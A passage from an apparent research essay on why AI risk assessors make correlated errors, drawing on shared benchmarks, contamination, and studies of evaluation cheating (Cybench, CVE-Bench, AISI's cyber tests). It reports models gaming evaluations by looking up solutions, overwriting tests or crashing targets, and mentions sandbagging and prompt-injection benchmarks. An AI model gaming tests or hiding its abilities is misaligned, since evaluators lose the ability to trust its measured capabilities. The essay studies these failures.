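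When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors had also cited the contrary evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. He studied only one claim and didn't test whether it was true, but other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that studies of an operation to remove lung tumours cited one another heavily, while an article questioning the operation's effectiveness was cited only twice. The bias can also favour findings of harm. In research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, publications that found harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*.

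Greenberg thought the myositis claim might have spread as a cascade. People in a cascade have contrary evidence and rationally set it aside, but many authors may not have known about the contrary data. That lack of awareness may help explain why the belief lasted, even though cascades are supposed to collapse easily.

### The case of Iraq's weapons

Several of these mechanisms appear in the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Official inquiries in Britain (the Butler review, 2004) and the United States (the Silberman–Robb commission, 2005) investigated the failures. The commission found that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

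The American belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons relied almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the codename Curveball. He talked to German intelligence, and American officers had almost no direct contact with him. The US Defense Department still circulated about a hundred reports of his claims, which turned out to be false. Other sources seemed to confirm his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator, but that source's reporting stayed in use.

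British assessments of the mobile laboratories also depended on Curveball, through an allied service's reports, which the Butler review judged seriously flawed. The British and American governments therefore appeared to confirm each other when both relied on the same person. Repetition had a similar effect inside the American government. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the president's daily intelligence briefings gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

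The two countries' analysts also shared an assumption. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western services had thought, and both inquiries found that this influenced later assessments. The Butler review described a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom. American analysts often took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. In Palley and Soll's model, averaging overweights a belief that everyone starts with, just as it overweights an observation that everyone has seen.

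Experts at the US Department of Energy doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no convincing case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Both were right, but their dissent didn't change the overall judgement.

The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure made analysts change a judgement, though it said the environment discouraged scepticism. It had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. This is also a single case, studied because it was a failure, so it can't show how often shared sources mislead intelligence services.

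### Other reasons for the same pattern

In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed the Iraq failure partly on *groupthink*, a term the psychologist Irving Janis used for the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of unity. One could distinguish groupthink from shared information by asking assessors for anonymous estimates before they meet. Groupthink is likely if they disagree in private and then agree in public. Assessors who are misled by the same evidence should already agree in private, even if they have never met.

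*Regulatory capture* means that a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. A captured body's mistakes should mostly favour that industry and be worst among officials with the closest ties to it. If the mistakes come from shared evidence instead, an academic who has no such ties but relies on the same tests should make them too. Some of them should also hurt the industry, such as when a contaminated benchmark makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

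Labs also have commercial reasons to play down a danger that would delay a release. If those reasons explain their agreement, their judgements should change when the incentives change but the evidence doesn't, such as when a lab assesses a competitor's model or an employee leaves the company. Internal documents might also show more concern than published ones. If misleading evidence explains the agreement instead, the same mistake would appear in both.

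If secrecy caused a shared blind spot, someone knew about the hazard but didn't tell the others. Internal records or former employees could later reveal this, and outside assessors should change their minds quickly once they see the withheld evidence. If everyone relied on a source that gave no sign of the hazard, the records should show that nobody had noticed it. But secrecy can also leave outsiders all relying on what a lab publishes, so finding secrecy doesn't rule out shared information as a cause.

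### Problems that are hard for everyone

People can also make the same mistakes because some problems are hard for everyone, whatever they have read. In those cases, giving assessors more varied sources may not help much. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from software.

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This method, *N-version programming*, works best if different versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students all worked from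 the same specification but could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

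Many of the common faults were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university couldn't explain them.

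Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures. For each input, let θ be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If we choose two programmers at random, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

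If failures were independent, the probability would be (average θ)². The actual probability equals this only if θ has zero variance, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on one input in 10,000. But if one input in 50 makes half of all programs fail and the rest cause no failures, the average failure rate is still 1%, while two programs fail together on one input in 200.

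Risk assessment could work the same way. If no one knows how to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests, teams that share no sources may all miss it. Better detection methods would help, but reading more varied sources might not.

This explanation is hard to separate from shared information, because θ depends on the programmers as well as the input. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. If a course had covered the point, the same inputs would have been easier. A gap in everyone's training can therefore look the same as an inherently hard problem.

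A shared specification can also cause shared errors. Knight and Leveson thought theirs was not to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Among 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Programs in different languages and from different agents still had failures in common.

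Using several programs was still worthwhile. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of possible groups of three had no failures.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the result of the 1986 experiment, and the researchers defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had been cautious about generalising from a single short program, but their experiment shows that people working separately can make many of the same mistakes.

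Assessors may make the same errors because a problem is hard or because they share a misleading source. One could distinguish these causes by giving the same questions to assessors who use the source and equally able assessors who don't. If the problem is hard for everyone, errors should coincide about as often between the groups as within them. If the source is misleading, errors should coincide more often among the assessors who use it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a suitable measure for software, the ratio of how often a flaw gets past both its builder and a checker to how often it would if their failures were independent. A ratio above 1 indicates correlated failure but doesn't identify the cause. Comparing the ratios for pairs with and without a common source could identify it. Both tests require questions with known answers.

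### When sharing helps

Shared information sometimes makes groups more accurate, though two experiments on estimation seem to give conflicting results. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students, in groups of 12, answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the other members' estimates or the average. Those students' answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but their collective estimates didn't become reliably more accurate.

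Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested 1,360 people online. In some networks of 40, each person saw the average estimate of four others and could then revise their own. The group's average moved closer to the truth. In other networks, one person was connected to everyone else, and the group moved towards that person's estimate. This improved the average only when the truth lay in the same direction as that person's estimate.

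A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 190, for an average of 140. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, their answers become 120, 135 and 165, which are closer together but still average 140. If the person who guessed 100 is more confident and moves only to 104, the average falls to about 135. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less.

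Lorenz and colleagues used small groups in which people could see either every estimate or the overall average. They judged collective accuracy mainly by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high guesses. Becker, Brackbill and Centola used larger networks, limited whom each person could see, and focused on the ordinary average and the median. They also had many more participants, which made modest improvements easier to detect. A field in which everyone follows one leading lab or benchmark is probably more like their centralised networks than the ones where sharing helped.

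Later research is also mixed. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) cites earlier findings that exchanging information can improve beliefs about uncontroversial facts. But *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019) found that social influence sometimes led to herding and made crowds less accurate.

The kind of information people exchange may also matter. Navajas and colleagues had a large audience answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss them in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the individual answers. In a follow-up with 100 students that WPSU (2018) described, groups most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together. The students in Zurich saw only each other's numbers, so they could not check the reasoning behind them.

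## Whether labs and evaluators rely on the same benchmarks

*Benchmark monoculture* means that many assessors rely on the same few tests. Critics may mean that a few institutions write most of the tests, that many assessors run the same ones, or that tests with different names measure the same ability. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, hundreds of institutions could publish tests while every lab runs the same two, or labs could run different tests that all measure the same ability.

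Labs and evaluators are most directly at risk of correlated errors when they run the same tests. The risk is less direct when a small group of people writes the tests. They may all overlook the same hazard, but assessors outside the group can still test for it.

### Who writes the tests

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, tried to measure how far a few institutions dominate testing. They started from a public registry of 248 benchmarks for language models, of which 134 met their requirements for open data, code and documentation. They gave each benchmark a score for "authority":

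authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

GitHub is a code-sharing site, and stars are its equivalent of likes. Citations are counted on a logarithmic scale, so 10,000 citations count only about twice as much as 100. The researchers then divided each benchmark's authority equally among its authors' institutions.

By this measure, one institution had 31% of all authority and the top three had nearly half. The United States, China and Britain produced 83% of the benchmarks. Authority had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that a few have almost everything. Model development was less concentrated, since the most prolific developer made only 17% of the models in the sample.

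The exact figures are doubtful. The researchers gave a language model the title and year of each paper and asked it to name each author's institution. "Unknown / unlisted" came seventh in their ranking of the best-connected institutions. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the robustness checks, the Gini coefficient starts at 0.675, not 0.89. The paper also reports a sum of squared shares, another measure of concentration, of 0.042, but a 31% share alone would contribute 0.096.

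A network of authors and institutions is also a poor guide to which benchmarks assessors use. Each benchmark is linked to its authors and their institutions, so one with a large team looks central even if nobody runs it. BIG-bench has about 450 links, more than six times as many as any other benchmark. Only three of the 20 benchmarks with the most authority are among the core tests in HELM, a test suite from Stanford. The registry also leaves out private tests, which matter a good deal for assessing dangerous capabilities. The study makes it plausible that a few countries and institutions write most of the well-known public tests, but it doesn't show that safety assessors depend on them.

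### Which tests they share

System cards are better evidence of which tests labs run. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OpenAI also used ExploitBench and ExploitGym to assess GPT-6 Astra. In biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio test that OpenAI also used for Astra.

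| Test | What the model has to do | Organisations that used it |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser engine into attacks | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known software flaws | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot virology experiments | OpenAI, Anthropic, SecureBio |
| Cybench | Solve problems from hacking competitions | Anthropic, CAISI, Dreadnode |
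| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs without help | OpenAI, CAISI, Epoch AI |

A test is in the table if at least two organisations are known to have used it or its results. Each organisation counts once, however many models it tested. The first three rows come from system cards published in 2026, while CAISI's uses date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show a single point in time. It gives a minimum for how much the organisations' tests overlap, because system cards cover many more tests. It also doesn't show how much weight each organisation gave a result.

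Much of the testing differs from one organization to the next. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google assesses its models' hacking ability with its own capture-the-flag challenges. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI also have their own cyber tests. In biology, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* also lists Anthropic's results on protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols. The overlap seems largest for public scores, which outsiders find easiest to compare, and smaller for the expert sessions and cyber ranges that provide the best evidence about attacks on hardened targets.

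ExploitBench shows how relying on the same benchmark could lead to shared errors. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a newer version, on which Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But Anthropic's models may have learnt from the same public material about the original flaws, in which case both labs' scores are too high for the same reason.

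The original ExploitBench, at 100%, is also *saturated*, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which leaves room for higher scores. Assessors have to replace a saturated test, and if they all choose the same replacement, their benchmarks will still overlap.

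### Different tests that give the same ranking

Even assessors who run different tests may learn much the same thing from them. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73, though the analysis elsewhere gives the number of benchmarks as 15. Tests of different subjects agreed almost as well (median 0.68) as tests of the same subject (0.79).

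Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so two tests of different abilities will agree if both cover many years. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculates the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half the variation and gives positive weight to tests as different as science questions, competition mathematics and programming. A second, much weaker pattern distinguishes models that are good at using computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that fit this pattern most strongly were all versions of Claude.

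The dominant pattern has two possible explanations, with different implications for blind spots. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, in which case a new capability test will mostly confirm the results of the old ones, and assessors lose little by sharing tests. Alternatively, developers may be working on many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. A test of something nobody has trained for could then give a surprising result, so relying on the usual tests would be riskier. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

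Neither analysis measures correlated errors. Two accurate tests will rank models alike because some models are better, but two contaminated tests can also rank them correctly while overstating every model's abilities. The ranking may be enough for choosing a model, but deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold requires knowing its level of ability. The benchmarks also mostly measure general ability, so the figure of 0.73 is weak evidence about tests for biological weapons or deception.

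Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found almost no agreement between safety benchmarks in how they rank models. They ran 12 models on three benchmarks and took the published scores for a fourth. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what unrelated rankings would produce. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did badly in 6% of cases on AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, but in every case on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads.

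This would be good evidence against monoculture if it held up, but there are reasons to doubt it. InjecAgent, one of the four tests, could hardly rank the models because ten of the 11 in the calculation scored zero. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both use hidden instructions, yet Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all of them on InjecAgent and none on AgentDojo.

The researchers obtained the AgentDojo figure by subtracting a "security" score from one. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking, and the correlation of −0.53 between AgentDojo and a test of rule-breaking under pressure should be +0.53. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result is genuine, partly because the models' rankings were similar in four of its five settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if all of them were reversed.

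### What the public tests leave out

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether AI agents act safely. They sorted the benchmarks by ten kinds of risk and found that seven touch on robustness but none is mainly about it. Robustness includes whether an agent stays safe when someone rewords a request, or when an early mistake carries through a long plan.

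Other risks have several benchmarks that take similar approaches. Seven benchmarks cover risks from an agent's memory, mostly by having an attacker plant something in it. None covers a more ordinary failure, in which software summarises a long history to save space and drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent took destructive actions after an instruction was lost this way. Only six of the 40 benchmarks test for dangerous tendencies in the model itself, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and all six date from 2025 or 2026.

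The benchmarks also have similar designs. Thirty-four of the 40 use a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools, and only one uses live systems. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so they can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything.

Li and colleagues suspect that less realistic tests make agents look safer than they are. They compare unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks on a realistic benchmark with a failure rate of 23.9% on one that used a language model to imitate the tools. The comparison is weak because the 23.9% is for the safest agent on that test and the two benchmarks used different tasks. Still, if an artificial setting does hide dangers, nearly everyone who relies on public tests will miss them.

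The catalogue leaves out whatever labs and institutes keep private, so they may have knowledge that fills some of its gaps. One author made the initial decisions about which risks each benchmark covered, and someone else might have decided differently. The gaps matter most to assessors without tests of their own, such as a regulator choosing among published ones.

### How much models cheated on Cybench

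Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. Competitors and organisers have posted solutions to many of them online, sometimes including the flag. A model with internet access can therefore look up an answer and get the same score as one that solved the challenge. Three groups have tried to measure how often this happens, and their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

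CAISI searched the records of its past tests for cheating. Its *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs. According to CAISI's full account, this was four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by its predecessor o3. The models used general programming tools to download solutions. In April 2026, researchers on the Meerkat project found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

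Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode published a much higher figure in July 2026. They gave 22 models one attempt each at 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked every record for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disputes. With no instructions about cheating, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 successful runs (37.1%), and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

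| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| As a share of | all runs | successful runs | successful runs |
| What counts | success because of cheating | success by finding a solution online or overwriting tests | success in a run that included any attempt to cheat |

The different denominators explain only part of the gap. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of all 506 runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Access to the web probably explains more. In Dreadnode's test, 96% of the cheating involved web searches. Dreadnode supplied tools for searching and reading web pages, and in this part of the experiment it didn't tell the models not to look for solutions. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general tools, and many of them were older models.

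The definitions differ too. Dreadnode counted any search for the solution as cheating, whether or not the model found it. A model that found nothing and then solved the challenge on its own would still count among the 78.

A further part of the experiment suggests that this happened often, or that models looked up answers they could have worked out. Dreadnode repeated the test but told the models to solve the challenges legitimately and not search for solutions. One model's run failed for other reasons. The other 21 models passed 204 challenges with this instruction, compared with 205 without it, and passes involving cheating fell to 30. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges in the original test, apparently cheating on 11, and 20 in the repeat, cheating on none.

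Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold, a figure that comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating. With the instruction, it passed nine without cheating and two by cheating. The 37.1% is therefore good evidence that models often look for answers when they can, but it overstates how much Cybench exaggerated their ability. Each model had only one attempt per challenge, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could move a model's score by about four challenges.

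Whatever the size of the error, the labs were exposed to it in the same way. Kouremetis and colleagues checked the published reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI assessed hacking ability, and none reported checking those results for cheating. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a success rate of nearly 100% on Cybench and called the test saturated. In Dreadnode's runs, the same model passed 17 to 20 of the 23 challenges, depending on the instructions. Dreadnode's limit of 30 minutes per challenge may explain some of the difference.

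Models try to cheat on evaluators' own tests as well as on public benchmarks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on the institute's own cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count attempts, and AISI reads the records by hand before publishing a result to make sure that cheating hasn't raised the score. The institute also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who use separate tests can therefore still make the same mistake, because the models have the same tendency to cheat on all of them.

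### How the faults in SWE-bench Verified came to light

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark that many assessors used to judge how well models work on their own. Each task comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model reads a description of the bug and changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 to fix faults in an earlier one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

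SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements. CAISI ran it, Epoch AI included it in its index of general capability, and OpenAI thought its Preparedness Framework should track progress in autonomous programming. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). This could have meant that models were reaching their limits or that the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

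Most of the faults made correct solutions fail. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another, the tests covered three bugs when the description included only one. The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score that could be expected from an honest solver.

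Some models had also seen answers to the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, including exact lines of code. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required, and it had apparently learned of the setting from later documentation.

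Faulty tests lowered models' scores, and leaked answers raised them. Both problems affected every lab, so comparing labs' scores would not have revealed either one. A forecaster who saw progress slow on SWE-bench Verified could have concluded that AI was improving more slowly at programming, and scores from three companies would have seemed to confirm it.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination. However, Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Datacurve, which found that 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the real fix in the project's history. If everyone follows OpenAI's advice, they will still rely on the same benchmark and share its flaws.

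### The case for common tests

Common tests have advantages. If every lab ran only its own, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a more capable model or an easier test. Cebrian and colleagues describe widely used benchmarks as a way to coordinate, which becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows. Hamin and Edelman want more standardisation, including agreed rules on which tools a model may use in each benchmark. The dispute over Cybench supports their case, since different rules about web access probably explain much of the wide gap among the three rates.

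People may also find mistakes in a test sooner when many of them use it. Suppose five assessors share a test with a hidden fault, and each has a 20% chance of finding it in any year. Together they have a 67% chance of finding it in the first year, and they take about a year and a half on average. If each had a separate test with its own fault, each fault would last five years on average. Added up across the five assessors, the time spent relying on a faulty test is 25 years with separate tests and about seven with a shared one.

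However, all five are wrong at the same time while the shared fault lasts, which can matter more than the total where one warning is enough to prevent a disaster. The calculation also holds only if all five keep looking. If four of them trust the fifth to check, the shared fault lasts as long as a private one and still misleads everybody.

The evidence so far supports both sides. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that models could find solutions in a project's history, and CAISI then searched its own records for the same behaviour. But OpenAI did not report the benchmark's faulty tests until 18 months after its release, and finding them took many hours of expert labour. Outsiders could question Anthropic's Cybench scores because the challenges were public, but they can't do the same for Google's internal challenges, for which Google publishes no scores.

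Private tests can also share material with public ones. CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, combines some of the public tasks with some of CAISI's own. Models succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of runs, a higher rate than CAISI found on Cybench or SWE-bench Verified. Several models crashed the target by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the specified flaw. The public version's developers had meanwhile closed some similar loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their fixes. AISI's Zero Energy range is a better example of a separate source. It can't share a faulty question with the labs' benchmarks, but few people outside AISI can check it for faults.

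## Whether they read the same papers, follow the same feeds and hire the same people

Two assessors can run separate tests and still have chosen them for the same reasons. People usually get the idea to test a model's knowledge of virology, or its willingness to scheme, from papers, colleagues and previous jobs. Researchers can rarely observe what people read, so they study indirect evidence, mainly citations and lists of authors.

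### What citations and co-authorship measure

*Citation overlap* is the share of references that two documents have in common. If one report cites 40 works, another cites 60, and 20 appear in both, together they cite 80 different works and their overlap is 25%. A high overlap suggests that the writers used the same evidence.

Two papers are *co-cited* when a later paper cites both. Co-citation shows which works later writers think of together, even if the original authors had never heard of each other. *Co-authorship* links people who have published together. They have almost certainly exchanged information, though perhaps only about one project.

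None of these measures shows what a person read. The misdirected citations that Greenberg found in research on a muscle disease suggest that authors sometimes cite papers they haven't read closely. People also read far more than they cite, and many staff at labs and institutes publish little or nothing. Citations and co-authorship don't show what people believe either, since people may cite a paper to attack it, and co-authors can disagree about everything outside their joint paper. An official may know all about a hazard but leave it out of a report because another department handles it.

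### Two literatures on the dangers of AI

Research on the dangers of AI has two main traditions. People in *AI safety* study highly capable systems that might deceive their developers, escape control or cause a catastrophe. People in *AI ethics* study harms such as discrimination and ask who is accountable for them. Tests for hacking, biological weapons and scheming belong mostly to AI safety. If the two groups ignore each other, an assessor who follows only one will miss problems that only the other has noticed.

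Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and the rest matched both. The researchers scored the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers by the keywords in those papers, and linked those who had written together.

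Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same field. If the fields were about the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. But the method raises the figure, because a joint paper counts towards the labels of everyone who wrote it. Someone who has written only about safety can't be linked to someone who has written only about ethics, since their joint paper would have to be only about safety and also only about ethics. Every link between the fields must therefore involve someone who has published on both subjects, as 51% of the authors in the network had. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the method.

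The best-connected authors lie on most of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the divide between the fields explains little of this concentration. The 1% of authors with the most connections lie on 58% of these paths, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%.

The distance between people in the co-author network is better evidence of separation. Within five co-author steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. The fields seem further apart than chance would make them, but by much less than the 83.1% suggests. The conferences also leave out preprints and companies' technical reports, which labs and evaluators use heavily.

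Researchers who never write together might still read one another, and the text of their papers can help show whether they do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. GPT-6 Luna, an AI model, then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the ideas of both.

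The model found no reference to the other field in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. It rated 95.4% of all papers low on both scales, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". Only 59 papers scored high on both. Another 32, mostly from ethics, engaged with the other field mainly to reject its outlook, for example by arguing that attention to future catastrophes obscures harm AI is already doing.

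These scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They got 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons wherever it disagreed with them and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had seen the model's answers before revising their own.

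"Disengagement" also covers papers that had no reason to mention the other field. A mathematical paper on how a network represents numbers would count, even if its author regularly read ethics papers. Low engagement is more worrying on subjects that matter to both fields, because someone who reads both could learn of a problem from either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such subjects, including leaked benchmarks, poor governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model is doing.

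Other subjects come up almost exclusively in one field. Only the ethics papers discussed people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, and concerns about AI agents colluding came almost entirely from the safety papers. Making systems robust to attack was a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers but of none of the 59 that combined the two fields. This divide shows that AI researchers don't all draw on the same sources, which counts against the broadest form of the first premise. But an assessor who draws on only one of these fields may not learn what researchers in the other know.

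### A shared culture within AI safety

The more direct evidence for shared sources of information concerns people within AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the study of risks to human survival. They looked at four places where the community forms its views: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

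In one account of a typical path into the field, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The student later builds language models at a company and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Others from the community go into universities and policy organisations, and all of them have read some of the same work.

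The student is imaginary, though Ahmed and colleagues say the path closely resembles real ones. Their study explains how staff at a lab, an evaluator and a government institute could come to share assumptions without working together. It doesn't measure how many of them took this path, or whether the people who took it make the same mistakes.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. One of these is checking other people's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations in some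 depth.

Navaie was the only person who judged the ten papers, and with so small a sample, the true proportion that cite an independent check could be as high as 28%. A paper also can't cite a replication that happens after it comes out. The result suggests that alignment researchers rarely wait for an independent check before publishing. People who read a paper soon after its release will therefore usually rely on one team's word, and if many assessors do so, they will share any mistake the team made.

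### The sources of the International AI Safety Report

The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report* shows some of what governments without their own institute learn second-hand. Bengio and colleagues use an asterisk to mark industry sources, meaning those published by a for-profit AI company or those with more than half of their authors affiliated with one.

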